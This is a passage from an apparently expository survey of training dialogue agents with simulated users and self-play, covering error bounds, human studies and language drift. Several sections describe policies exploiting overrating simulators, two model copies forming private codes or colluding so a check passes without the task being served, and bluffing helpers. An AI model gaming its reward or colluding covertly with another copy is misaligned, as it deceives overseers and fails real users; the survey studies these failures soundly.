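By turn t, the drift is at most the sum of the earlier errors. The expected reward in that turn can differ by at most R_max · (Δₜ + δₜ). Adding up this bound over all turns gives the theorem, since an error at turn i counts in that turn and in every later one, H − i times in all.

Suppose R_max is 1 and the error is 0.1 in every turn. For a five-turn conversation, the bound is 0.1 × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 1.5, out of a possible total of 5. For ten turns, it is 0.1 × 55 = 5.5, out of a possible 10. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the bound and raises it from 30% to 55% of the possible total. At nineteen turns, the bound equals the possible total and excludes no possible gap. If rewards can't fall below zero, a slightly tighter argument halves these bounds, but they still grow with the square of the length.

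That growth depends on rewarding the policy in every turn. Many tasks, including the experiments in the same paper, give a reward only once, when a program or judge checks the final result. The same steps then give a bound of R_max · Σ δᵢ, which grows only in proportion to the conversation's length. With the numbers above, the bound is 0.5 for five turns and 1 for ten, out of a maximum score of 1. A single reward at the end therefore removes the quadratic growth, but the same errors can affect a larger share of the score because the whole score depends on how the conversation ends.

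The 0.1 is only an illustration, and we shouldn't expect to measure δ directly. A person and a model seldom write exactly the same sentence, so if the error were measured over exact wording, it would be close to 2 and the bound would be useless. A useful version would have to group messages by what matters for the task, such as whether the customer accepts the room.

Existing checks miss many faults in simulated users. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users, such as approving broken work, stopping too early and pursuing the wrong goal. It then tested four published ways of evaluating simulators on the faulty users and on normal ones. Three of the methods detected five or six of the ten faults. The fourth, adapted from the study that introduced the User-Sim Index, detected none. Some of the combined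 scores favoured users who approved broken work. The simulated users in this test were working on long projects such as web apps and games, so the index may do better on customer service, which it was designed for. But a good score on any of these checks is weak evidence that a simulator's errors are small.

### Why training makes the gap matter more

The bound is a worst case for a policy that somebody has already chosen. Training does the choosing, and it picks whichever policy scores highest with the simulator. Call that policy π̂, and call the policy that would serve real users best π*. Since π̂ scores at least as well as π* in simulation, it follows that:

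J_real(π*) − J_real(π̂) ≤ [J_real(π*) − J_sim(π*)] + [J_sim(π̂) − J_real(π̂)]

The first bracket is how much the simulator underestimates the best policy, and the second is how much it overestimates the trained policy. Each can be as large as the theorem's bound. In the five-turn example, the trained policy could score up to 3 points lower than the best one, out of a possible 5.

The second bracket is more worrying because training tends to enlarge it. A policy can score well in simulation because it is good or because the simulator overrates it, and the reward doesn't distinguish the two. The longer a model is trained for high scores, the more likely it is to learn an overrated policy. Such policies are easy to find when, for instance, the simulated user accepts wrong answers.

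The error δ also depends on the policy, because it is an average over that policy's own conversations. A developer who measures the simulator's error before training has measured it only for the untrained policy. If the policy plays the user with live shared weights, the simulator also changes at every update. The theorem applies to such a user at any one moment, but it does not establish whether the error will grow or shrink as the policy and simulator change together.

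### Training on recorded conversations instead

A developer could avoid simulated users by training on logs of real conversations. The usual method is to cut a recorded conversation before one of the assistant's replies, have the policy write that reply, and score it. The user messages are all real, but the earlier assistant replies came from whichever assistant was in use at the time, so the policy never has to continue from its own earlier replies or from users' reactions to them.

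*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* derives a matching bound for this method. Let π′ be the assistant that produced the logs, and let εᵢ be the distance between its replies and the new policy's replies at turn i, averaged over the logged histories:

|J(π) − J(π′)| ≤ R_max · Σ (H − i) · εᵢ

The proof has the same steps, with differences between assistants in place of differences between users. The paper's example is a mathematics tutor that makes a small mistake in its first reply. A real student would object or get confused, and the conversation would diverge from the logged one. A tutor trained only on good transcripts has not practiced recovering from its own mistake.

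This second bound limits change in both directions. A policy has to depart from the old assistant to improve on it, so a large ε is not a fault. But the further the policy departs, the less we can learn from the logs about what users would do next.

Apart from cost, the main reason to use simulation is that it lets an agent explore conversations that appear in no log. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) made this argument before large language models existed, and presented the resulting agent as a starting point for further learning with real people. A survey, *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018), called the difference between simulators and humans the major limitation of the method. Training on logs avoids this problem because the users are real, but the policy then learns from conversations it would not have had instead of its own.

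*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* compares the two experimentally. The policy was a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and the simulated user was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, so they came from different model families. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, played the human in the tests. BLEU measures how much the edited document overlaps with a reference text.

| Training | Document editing (BLEU) | Mathematics (accuracy) |
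|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Recorded conversations | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Simulated user, prompted only | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Simulated user, further trained | 34.6 | 91.5% |

Training with the prompted user made the policy better at mathematics but worse at editing. It also made the policy write more, about 4,000 tokens per editing conversation instead of 2,500. A misleading user probably does more harm in editing because the policy has to learn what the user wants from the user's messages, whereas a mathematical answer is right or wrong whatever the student said.

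The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the further-trained user learned by imitating Qwen3-235B, the same model that played the human in the tests. The recorded conversations also came from Qwen3-235B. In mathematics, the advantage over the prompted user is also within the variation between runs. The drop in editing is several times larger than that variation and is the firmest result here, but it shows that a policy failed to transfer to another simulator, not that it failed to transfer to people.

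### What older dialogue systems showed

Researchers in spoken dialogue were testing transfer between simulators twenty years ago. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (Shi, Qian and colleagues, 2019) credits the idea to a 2005 paper by Schatzmann and colleagues on how the choice of user model affects the dialogue strategies a system learns. Tests with people were expensive, so they proposed comparing user models with one another. Testing a policy with simulators it did not train against is now called cross-simulator evaluation. In 2009, Schatzmann and Young found that better automatic scores did not guarantee better results in real use.

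Shi and colleagues then built six simulators and compared them on a restaurant-booking task. Three followed the same hand-written rules about what the user should do next and differed only in wording. One of these filled in templates, one retrieved sentences that real users had written, and one generated new sentences. The other three simulators learned the user's behaviour from recorded dialogues. The researchers trained one booking system against each simulator, with the same reward throughout, and had 100 crowd workers try each system. The simulators were rules or small networks that shared no weights with the booking systems.

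| Simulator used in training | Success with that simulator | Average success with all six | Problems solved, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, templates | 98.3% | 82.0% | 81.4% |
| Rules, retrieved sentences | 92.5% | 93.5% | 90.6% |
| Rules, generated sentences | 98.0% | 88.2% | 90.4% |
| Learned, templates | 97.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Learned, retrieved sentences | 96.5% | 57.3% | 82.3% |
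| Learned, single network | 79.8% | 46.1% | 60.7% |

Every system did better with its own simulator than with people, by 2 to 20 percentage points. A system's success with its own simulator was also almost useless for choosing between systems. Its rank correlation with the human results, calculated from this table, is only 0.14, compared with 0.83 for average success with all six simulators. Six systems are too few to make these figures very precise, and several of the human scores lie within each other's margins of error, but the difference between the two correlations is large.

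Changing only the simulated user's wording sharply reduced one policy's success rate. The system trained with templates succeeded in 97.5% of conversations with the template simulator, but in only 54.0% when the simulator followed the same rules and expressed its decisions in real users' sentences. The system trained on real sentences did no worse with templates, succeeding in 96.0% of conversations. A self-played user is probably closer to the template case, because its phrasing is the policy's own.

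Learning from data did not make the simulators better here. The learned simulators followed the most common paths through the recorded dialogues and rarely asked whether the system had anything else to offer, so the systems trained with them were unprepared when real people asked. A convincing transcript also did not mean a useful simulator. Ten volunteers who read the simulated dialogues gave the learned simulator with templates the highest overall rating, 4.74. They gave only 3.74 to the simulator that used rules and retrieved sentences, although it trained the system that people liked best.

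### One training recipe, four simulated users

Suh and colleagues ran the most careful test on modern language models. They changed only the simulated user and kept the starting assistant, judges, scoring instructions and algorithm the same. The assistant was the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and all the simulated users were built on the 14-billion-parameter version.

The plain role-player was a model prompted to act as a user from the first message, with instructions adapted from CollabLLM. A second version began each conversation with a real user's opening message and role-played the rest. A third also gave the role-player a persona, such as an impatient user, a careless typist, or someone who asks for things the assistant can't do. The learned simulator was the same 14-billion-parameter model, trained further on what real users wrote in about 269,000 chat logs. Each training run used roughly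 100,000 simulated conversations of up to five exchanges.

Then 283 people tried the results. Each participant chose something to write, such as a blog post or a personal statement, and worked on it with two anonymous assistants for at least five turns. At every turn they saw both replies side by side, picked the better one, and continued from there. With ties counted as half a win, the results were:

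| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with plain role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with learned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with learned simulator, against plain role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-player raised the assistant's average score from the judges, in conversations with that simulated user, from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But people couldn't reliably tell the trained assistant from the untrained one. The interval is consistent with a small benefit or a small harm, but not with anything close to the improvement seen in simulation.

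The participants' comments suggest what each assistant learned in training. They liked the role-play-trained assistant for its complete drafts and clean structure, but often said it was stiff and used too many bullet points. They described the assistant trained with the learned simulator as more personal and more aware of context, though some found its responses too long or too literary.

The study's result doesn't rule out gains from a better prompt, because people tested only the plain role-player, the weakest of the three role-playing versions. The study was also limited to writing tasks in English, where the user's taste matters a great deal.

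### Results on real requests

An automated test, WildBench, covered all four simulated users and a wider range of tasks. It contains 1,024 real conversations, each cut off after the user's last message. The assistant writes the next reply, and judge models check it against about eleven requirements made for that conversation. Suh and colleagues used three judges that were not used in training.

| Simulated user in training | Wins against the untrained assistant | Requirements met |
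|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.1% |
| Plain role-player | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-player with real opening | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-player with real opening and persona | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Learned simulator | 68.4% | 61.5% |

Here even the plain role-player helped a little, and the better prompts helped more. The learned simulator still produced the strongest assistant, which beat the one trained with personas in 58.5% of direct comparisons. Repeating the experiment with a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter assistant gave the same ranking.

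The choice of simulated user mattered most in tasks with no single right answer. Training with the learned simulator instead of the plain role-player raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 points in creative writing and 10.2 points in editing. The difference was not significant in mathematics and coding. This matches the Gemma experiment, in which a poor simulated user harmed results in editing but not in mathematics.

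### Changing the simulated user after training

Suh and colleagues also paired every trained assistant with every simulated user. The table gives the judges' scores out of 100, with the trained assistants in columns. The last row gives the scores with a second learned simulator, which no assistant had trained with. Its data came from later conversations, mostly with newer assistants, and didn't overlap with the first learned simulator's data.

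| User in the test | Untrained | Plain role-player | Real opening | Persona | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Persona | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Learned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second learned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because easier users raise every assistant's score. The assistant trained with the plain role-player scored 20.0 points higher than the untrained one when tested with that role-player, but only 11.9 points higher with the second learned simulator. The assistant trained with the first learned simulator gained between 20 and 25 points with every user in the table. It also matched the role-play-trained assistants when tested with their training partners, which it had not trained with.

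Cross-simulator evaluation therefore ranked the assistants correctly but overestimated the weaker one, showing a gain of about 12 points for an assistant that people did not prefer at all. One possible reason is that these scores came from the same two judges that had supplied the reward. Part of the remaining gain may come from learning what those judges score highly, and changing the simulated user can't reveal that.

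### Longer conversations and larger simulators

The theorem predicts that differences between users matter more as a conversation goes on. Suh and colleagues found something similar when they compared the assistant trained with the learned simulator to the one trained with the real-opening role-player. When the role-player was the user, the gap between their scores stayed about the same at every conversation length. When the learned simulator was the user, both assistants scored lower in longer conversations, but the score of the one trained with the role-player fell faster, and the gap widened.

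The researchers compare this to the way errors build up when a policy encounters situations it wasn't trained on. That fits the theorem, but five exchanges are too few to tell whether the growth follows any particular curve. The learned simulator's later messages could also simply be harder to answer. In the human study, the preference for the assistant trained with the learned simulator also tended to grow over the turns, but with only about 90 participants per comparison, the figures for single turns are imprecise.

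Using a larger model to role-play the user did not solve the problem. When Suh and colleagues ran the persona version on the newer Qwen3, at 14 and 32 billion parameters, the resulting assistants beat the untrained one in 60.0% and 63.3% of WildBench comparisons, close to the original 61.3%. Size did help the learned simulator. Its versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters produced assistants that won 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of comparisons, with nearly all the improvement coming from the largest. Even the smallest learned simulator produced a better assistant than the largest role-player did. This is discouraging for self-play, where the simulated user is a role-player that improves only as the policy does.

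Not every error carried over to the trained assistant. The researchers compared each simulator's messages with real ones on nine measures and checked which measures tracked the WildBench results. Simulators that were closer to real users in meaning, in the spread of message lengths and in when they ended the conversation tended to have better assistants. Average word length and capitalisation showed no such link. The role-players almost never ended a conversation, so the assistants trained with them rarely encountered a user who leaves. The evidence is tentative because there were so few simulators, but it suggests that developers should worry more about what a simulated user asks for and when it stops than about whether it types like a person.

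### When recorded conversations win

Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant on recorded conversations, with the same judges and algorithm but no simulated user. On WildBench, this assistant beat every role-play-trained assistant, winning 63.0% of comparisons with the plain version and 57.9% with the persona version. It roughly tied with the assistant trained with the learned simulator, winning 49.3% of comparisons.

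The researchers point out that WildBench favours training on logs, because both the test and the training give the assistant a fixed conversation and ask for one reply. But the log-trained assistant also did well in live simulated conversations. With the second learned simulator as the user, it scored 80.9, compared with 76.8 for the persona-trained assistant and 82.8 for the one trained with the first learned simulator.

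A policy that practises its own conversations should have an advantage over one trained on logs. In this experiment, practice was better overall only when the simulated user had learned from real people. With a role-played user, the errors it introduced seem to have outweighed the benefit. In the Gemma experiment, practice with a role-played user did beat training on logs in mathematics, but not in editing.

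The study's setup was close to self-play but not the same. The assistant and the model playing its users came from one model family and probably shared much of their training data and many tendencies. But the user model was nearly five times larger and had its own weights, which stayed frozen. If the 3-billion-parameter policy had also played the user, it would have been a weaker role-player with exactly the same errors as the assistant. There is therefore reason to expect results no better than the plain role-player's, but the study did not test this.

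### Human tests in which role-played users helped

Wu and colleagues got a much better result from role-played users. CollabLLM, described earlier, raised satisfaction and saved time. Each participant worked with one assistant for at least eight turns and rated it from 1 to 10. Of those who used CollabLLM, 56.9% rated the finished document as very good, compared with 39.3% of those who used the untrained model.

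The gain did not come only from asking questions. A third group used the untrained model with a prompt that told it to be proactive and ask for clarification. CollabLLM's users finished 15.6% faster than that group and gave higher average ratings throughout. Some of CollabLLM's users still complained that it asked for information they had already given. A simulated user will answer the same question twice without getting annoyed, so little in training besides the length penalty discouraged repeated questions.

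This is hard to reconcile with the 50.6% that Suh and colleagues found, because they adapted their role-player's instructions, judges' instructions and human study design from Wu and colleagues' work. Several differences could explain the gap. Wu and colleagues used a larger policy and a simulated user from another developer. They trained on document writing, the same kind of task they used in their human study, while Suh and colleagues trained on general chat. Wu and colleagues' reward also included a comparison with a reference document, which a simulated user's politeness can't inflate.

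The length of the simulation may matter as well. Wu and colleagues found that scoring a reply by looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between benefit and computation. By the theorem's logic, a short look-ahead gives the simulator fewer turns in which to drift, although the conversation before that point was simulated too. The studies also collected people's opinions differently, and rating one assistant can produce different answers from choosing between two replies. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so the two studies together support only the conclusion that role-played users can train a better assistant for real people, but that a rising score in simulation does not guarantee one.

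Qian and colleagues report another encouraging result, though on a different question. They trained their policies with a simulated user played by a larger model from the same family, and usually tested them with GPT-4o as the user. When they replaced GPT-4o with people in two guessing games, where the model asks questions to work out a hidden answer, the 4-billion-parameter policy's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30 in one game and from 0.61 to 0.78 in the other. The 8-billion-parameter policy's score rose from 0.56 to 0.78 in the second game.

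In these games, people were easier users than GPT-4o, which usually answered with a bare yes, no or maybe. The participants treated the game as a joint effort and offered hints, for example that an event was in the past but not very far back. So results with simulated users don't always overstate how well a policy does with people. But the researchers didn't have people play with an untrained model, which might have benefited from the hints just as much, so the test can't show how much of the success came from training.

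Qian and colleagues included untrained models in their tests with GPT-4o as the user. Across all eight environments, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.29 before any training and 0.53 in its best trained version, even though a different simulated user was used in reinforcement learning. The gains therefore transferred between simulators, although the model had already seen some of how GPT-4o plays a user in the conversations it imitated beforehand. Training with GPT-4o as the user throughout generally raised the scores further. Qian and colleagues think this is probably because the model then had the same user in training and in the test.

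## How two copies of a model adapt to each other

In almost every experiment so far, the simulated user stayed the same while the policy learned. Suh and colleagues, for example, froze all four of their simulators. When the policy also plays the user with its current weights, each update changes both sides of the conversation, and the two can settle on habits that work only between them. Researchers have studied this mainly in cooperative games and in small language models that describe pictures or translate sentences for each other.

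### Competition and cooperation

Self-play has produced programs that beat human experts at Go and Dota without ever practising with people. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) argues that this works because those games are competitive. The paper shows the difference between competitive and cooperative games with two tiny games in which an AI chooses left or right, and then a person chooses left or right.

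In the competitive game, the person wants the AI's score to be low. The AI goes right, where it gets 3 points if the person plays well and 7 if the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, both players want the same score to be high. The AI goes left, because both players get 8 points there if the person chooses the best reply. If the person makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst result in the game.

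The same holds for larger games. Let J(π, ρ) be the AI's expected score when it plays strategy π and its partner or opponent plays ρ, and suppose that perfect self-play has found the pair π* and ρ*. Then, for every other ρ:

Competitive, with opposed scores: J(π*, ρ) ≥ J(π*, ρ*)

Cooperative, with one shared score: J(π*, ρ) ≤ J(π*, ρ*)

A model's self-play score is a minimum in a competitive game, where a weaker opponent can only raise it, but a maximum in a cooperative game. Self-play doesn't measure how far the cooperative score will fall with a different partner.

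Self-play also explores less in cooperative games than in competitive ones. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) points out that a competitive player keeps gaining from its opponent's weaknesses, which forces the opponent to change and creates new situations for both. Once two cooperating players find an arrangement that works, neither gains by changing its own behavior alone, so they stop discovering other arrangements.

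Their simplest example is a grid with two players and two green squares, where the players score only if they stand on different squares. One training run may settle on red going up and blue going down, and another on the reverse. Both solutions are perfect, but the red player from one run and the blue player from the other would go to the same square. Each pair has learned a convention, a way of signalling or dividing work that the two partners share and an outsider may not understand. Carroll and colleagues mention a stranger convention from the card game Hanabi, where agents trained together used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable.

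### Overcooked, with people

Carroll and colleagues built a simple version of the cooking game Overcooked to test whether conventions cause trouble when the partner is a person. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and deliver it on a plate for 20 points. The game had five kitchens. Some were so cramped that the cooks blocked each other, and in one, neither cook could finish a soup alone.

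The researchers trained one kind of agent by self-play and another by population-based training, in which several agents practise together and altered copies of the best replace the worst. A third kind began with self-play and gradually switched to practising with a human model, a small network that imitated recorded games between people. For testing, the researchers built a separate "proxy human" from recordings they had held back.

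The self-play agents did very well when paired with themselves, but with the proxy human they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. Agents from population-based training had the same problem. The agent trained with the human model did much better, even though that model was crude and needed a rule to free it when it got stuck walking into its partner.

Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each paired with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both alternatives in three kitchens and about as well as the better one in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than with the proxy human. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people worked out the self-play agents' habits and adjusted to them, which the proxy human could not do. Some habits were easy to spot. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example,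 the agents usually moved in only one direction for a given part of the job, and kept bumping into the other player until that person gave way. So an agent can score decently with people even when the people do most of the adapting.

### Unfamiliar situations or incompatible conventions

Carroll and colleagues raised another possible explanation, that practice with an erratic human model simply exposed the agent to more situations. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *OvercookedV2*. They trained ten self-play agents separately and paired them with each other, which researchers call cross-play. They then repeated the training but started some practice games from positions that had come up when agents from different runs played together. Each agent still practised only with itself.

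| Kitchen | With itself | With other runs | With itself, extra positions | With other runs, extra positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The extra positions more than doubled the cross-play score in two kitchens and nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the failure in Overcooked came from unfamiliar situations rather than incompatible conventions. That conclusion fits Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, but in Coordination Ring the gap only shrank from 118 to 71 points. Agreement between runs also doesn't guarantee agreement with people. Asymmetric Advantages showed no gap between runs, but Carroll and colleagues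 had seen their self-play agents in that kitchen wait beside one pot while people filled the other.

Gessler and colleagues then designed kitchens where conventions should matter. Only one cook can see which recipe to make, and must tell the other. In some kitchens, that cook can press a button that displays the recipe, for a small penalty. Self-play agents avoided the penalty by inventing signals, such as leaving a certain ingredient on the middle counter. In the simplest of these kitchens, they scored 154 with themselves and −55 with agents from other runs, which sometimes stood still or kept delivering the wrong dish. Practice from extra positions raised the cross-play score only to −17. Other-play, which discourages arbitrary choices by randomly relabelling the ingredients during training, raised it to 4.

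A simulated conversation is more like these kitchens than the original ones, because only the simulated user is given the goal. Live self-play therefore rewards the two roles for exchanging information efficiently, whether or not a real customer would communicate that way.

### More kitchens and more partners

Carroll and colleagues had also guessed that self-play might work better if one agent had to cope with many kitchens, since general habits would then be more useful than habits suited to one kitchen. Jha and colleagues built a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens and trained agents by self-play across a large sample of them. These agents worked better with people than did agents trained in a single kitchen with a population of partners, and people rated them the best to cooperate with. Self-play can therefore produce an agent that works well with people if the tasks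 vary enough.

Training on varied tasks does not always prevent two copies of a model from forming a convention that other partners don't share. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a foraging game in which two agents score only by meeting at the same one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play on many layouts coped with new goal positions, but their scores dropped when they played with an unfamiliar partner, because each training run had formed its own convention.

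The researchers used those differences as a remedy. They trained several agents by self-play across many layouts, saved early, middle and late versions of each, and froze them. A new agent then practised with all of these frozen versions across many layouts. It also had to predict what the game would look like after each move, which is hard without anticipating the partner. In new layouts with new partners, it scored about twice as much as the self-play agents.

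In Overcooked, 73 people each played in one of two kitchens with agents from six methods. The new method's agents had the highest average score, although they had not been trained in either kitchen and some of the other agents had been trained specifically for those kitchens. Participants also found them more adaptable and less frustrating. The test did not include kitchens with hidden recipes, where conventions are most harmful, and Zhang, Liang and colleagues note that the variety of partners limits how well the method can work.

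### When the convention is in the language

In conversation, a convention can be a private use of words. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) studied this with a picture game. A speaker saw two cartoon scenes and described one, and a listener had to pick the right scene from the description. Both got a reward if the listener succeeded. The speaker and listener were small networks with separate weights that learned together.

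Training on such rewards can make a model's language depart from ordinary human use, which researchers call language drift. Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- Structural drift is a loss of grammar or fluency. One speaker described a scene as "it is camping camping" and went on repeating the word. To measure this, the researchers check how probable the message is under a language model that hasn't played the game.
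- Semantic drift is a change in what words refer to, as when a speaker used "tree" for the ground. The measure is how probable the message is as a caption for the picture.
- Pragmatic drift is a gap between how the speaker's partner interprets a message and how a person does. The researchers estimate it by subtracting people's success from the partner's success.

They had people play the listener, with 400 judgements for each speaker. These are the results on the harder pairs of pictures, where guessing gives 50%:

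| How the speaker learned | Success with the listener it trained with | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward only, no human language | 98% | 50% |
| Human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Human captions, then game reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and game reward together | 94% | 71% |
| Game reward only chooses among finished captions | 92% | 81% |
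| The same, with a learned model of the listener | 83% | 86% |

The speaker that learned from the game alone was nearly perfect with its partner but useless to people. A more worrying result for language models came from a speaker that had already learned some English. Training on the game raised its success with its partner from 77% to 82% but lowered its success with people from 78% to 62%. A penalty for departing from the original model, like the one in many GRPO implementations, recovered less than half of the drop with people. People understood the speaker best when training left the caption-writing network unchanged and only taught the speaker which caption to choose.

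Even perfect English did not rule out pragmatic drift. In another experiment, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the picture. When training adjusted only the choice of caption, the partner succeeded 88% of the time and people succeeded 92% of the time. When training also adjusted the networks that both players used to see the pictures, the partner's success rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. The fall among people is small enough that some of it may be chance, but the partner went from 4 points behind people to 8 points ahead.

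One of the captions was "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. People had to guess which picture it described, but the listener picked correctly. The researchers suggest that the pair had come to use the phrase to mean something more specific, perhaps a yellow hat or a slightly darker image. The caption would look normal to a reader and would pass a check for grammar or truth.

Freezing the listener helped in most cases. The researchers trained a listener on well-chosen human captions, then fixed its weights and used it only to supply the reward. Training with this frozen listener raised the success rate with people from 69% to 75% for the captioning speaker with the drift penalty, and from 81% to 86% for the speaker that chose among finished captions. But the rate fell from 71% to 68% for the speaker that learned captions and the game together.

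### Seeded iterated learning

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, let both partners learn but repeatedly filter what they have learned. The method borrows from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. It starts with a sender and a receiver trained on human language, called the students, and then repeats these steps:

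1. Copy both students to make a pair of teachers.
2. Let the teachers train together on the task for a limited time, with a reward for success.
3. Have the teacher sender write messages for a fresh set of examples.
4. Train the student sender to imitate those messages, again for a limited time.
5. Train the student receiver on the task with the new student sender, whose weights stay fixed for this step.

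This works because training time is limited. Regular patterns in the teacher's messages are easier to learn than one-off quirks, so a student that stops training early picks up more of the language and less of the private code. If the teachers train together for too long, they will already have drifted by the time the student copies them.

The main test was a translation game in which the sender translated French into English and the receiver translated that English into German. The reward depended only on the German, so the English could drift. Lu and colleagues scored both translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text.

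| Training | Change in German | Change in English |
|---|---|---|
| Sender frozen | +5.3 | 0 |
| Both learn together | +11.3 | −10.2 |
| Seeded iterated learning | +12.6 | about 0 |

Ordinary joint training improved the German but degraded the English, which came to include repeated words and invented ones such as "acacgame". Freezing the sender protected the English but lost more than half of the improvement in German. Seeded iterated learning preserved both the English and the improvement in German. After a switch back to ordinary joint training partway through, the English score soon began to drop, so the pressure to drift had been present throughout.

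A simpler remedy is to keep training on human examples alongside the game. With enough weight on those examples, the English was 1.2 points better than with seeded iterated learning, but the German was 3.6 points worse.

These results do not show that seeded iterated learning prevents private meanings. No people took part, and the scores measure how closely the English matched reference captions. "Mike has a hat" would pass such a test even if a pair regularly used it to mean a yellow hat. A student might well learn that habit too, since it is fluent and consistent.

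### Collusion, and where it can arise

Partners that share a convention may still do the task, as in the translation game, where the German improved. Collusion is a different failure, in which both roles raise a shared reward in a way that does not serve the task. Training can produce it without intent or planning, by making both roles more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

Suppose the Lisbon customer and the booking agent share a reward for every booking the customer accepts. They can raise the reward if the agent offers a room immediately and the customer accepts the first one offered, but the agent then learns nothing about finding a suitable room. A program that checks the booking against the customer's hidden goal would prevent this, but not every shortcut. For example, the customer could state the whole goal in the first message. The bookings would then be correct, but the agent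 would get no practice asking questions.

Checking that the agent completed the task doesn't prevent the two copies from developing a private code. If the customer says "Porto" whenever the goal is Lisbon, and the agent has learned to book Lisbon, the check passes. *Two Approaches to Building Collaborative, Task-Oriented Dialog Agents through Self-Play* (2021) dealt with such "secret languages" in a very simple trip-booking task where both bots learned. It added a reward for the passenger bot for telling the truth. This reward is easy to compute when a program can compare the stated destination with the real one, but much harder when a customer describes what kind of hotel they like.

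Which of these failures can occur depends on how the developer supplies the user:

| Arrangement | Shared conventions | Collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Separate frozen model | Cannot develop | Cannot develop |
| Frozen copy of the policy | Cannot develop | Cannot develop |
| Refreshed copy | Can develop from one refresh to the next | Possible as a side effect |
| Live shared weights | Can develop at every update | Possible, and directly rewarded if training covers the user's words |

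A frozen user can't adapt to the policy from one rollout to the next, but the policy can still learn to exploit the user's fixed habits. Phan and colleagues train their user simulator first and freeze it before the agent starts to learn.

When the simulated user is a frozen copy of the policy that is refreshed during training, the policy first adapts to an older version of itself. Suppose it learns to offer rooms in a clipped shorthand. The next copy has the same weights as the policy, so it is likely to respond to that shorthand as normal language, and the policy can then shorten it further. The simulated user therefore still changes with the policy at each refresh, even though each copy is fixed while in use.

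If the model and its simulated user share live weights and the developer masks the user's words in training, the user can become easier to serve only by accident. If the developer instead rewards those words for the shared outcome, training directly favours an easy user. Models with separate weights can also adapt to each other. The speaker and listener in the picture game had separate weights, but they shared a reward, could adapt to each other, and developed private meanings.

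### What the user understands without being told

A frozen copy can produce a milder effect that looks like a convention. Suppose the policy offers a room "near the Baixa" without explaining that this is the flat central district of Lisbon. A copy of the policy has the information to judge the offer, but a visitor who has never heard of the Baixa doesn't. The copies share this information because they learned the same facts before training began, not because they developed a convention during it.

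The policy can learn to rely on knowledge it shares with the simulated user. If explanations never improve the simulated user's decisions and the reward favours short conversations, training will tend to remove them. The simulated user doesn't change in this case, so the effect is limited to what the copies already both know. A convention between them can keep growing, because each change on one side allows a further change on the other.

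The two also differ in timing, since shared knowledge should help before the first update, while a convention has to develop during training. In the τ-bench comparisons described earlier, GPT-4o did no better with itself as the customer than with most other models, so there was little sign that shared knowledge helped. But those tasks involve order numbers and return policies, and success depends little on inferring what the other side leaves unsaid.

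### Self-play that taught useful habits

Self-play between cooperating copies doesn't always go wrong. *Don't lie to your friends* (Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues, 2025) used it to teach a language model when to admit uncertainty. One set of weights, from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, played an asker and two helpers. The asker received a factual question and passed it to the helpers, one of which could search Wikipedia and the other medical abstracts. Each helper either searched or relied on memory, then marked its reply as an answer or a hedge. The asker then chose a final answer. All three received the same reward, based on whether that answer was correct, minus a small penalty for each search.

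The reward did not measure honesty directly, but honesty still increased it because the asker usually trusted a confident answer over a hedge, so a helper that bluffed could lead the group to the wrong answer. A simplified game with two helpers shows when this incentive holds. Each helper either searches and answers confidently, or guesses and hedges. If only one is confident, the asker uses that reply. Otherwise, the asker picks one at random.

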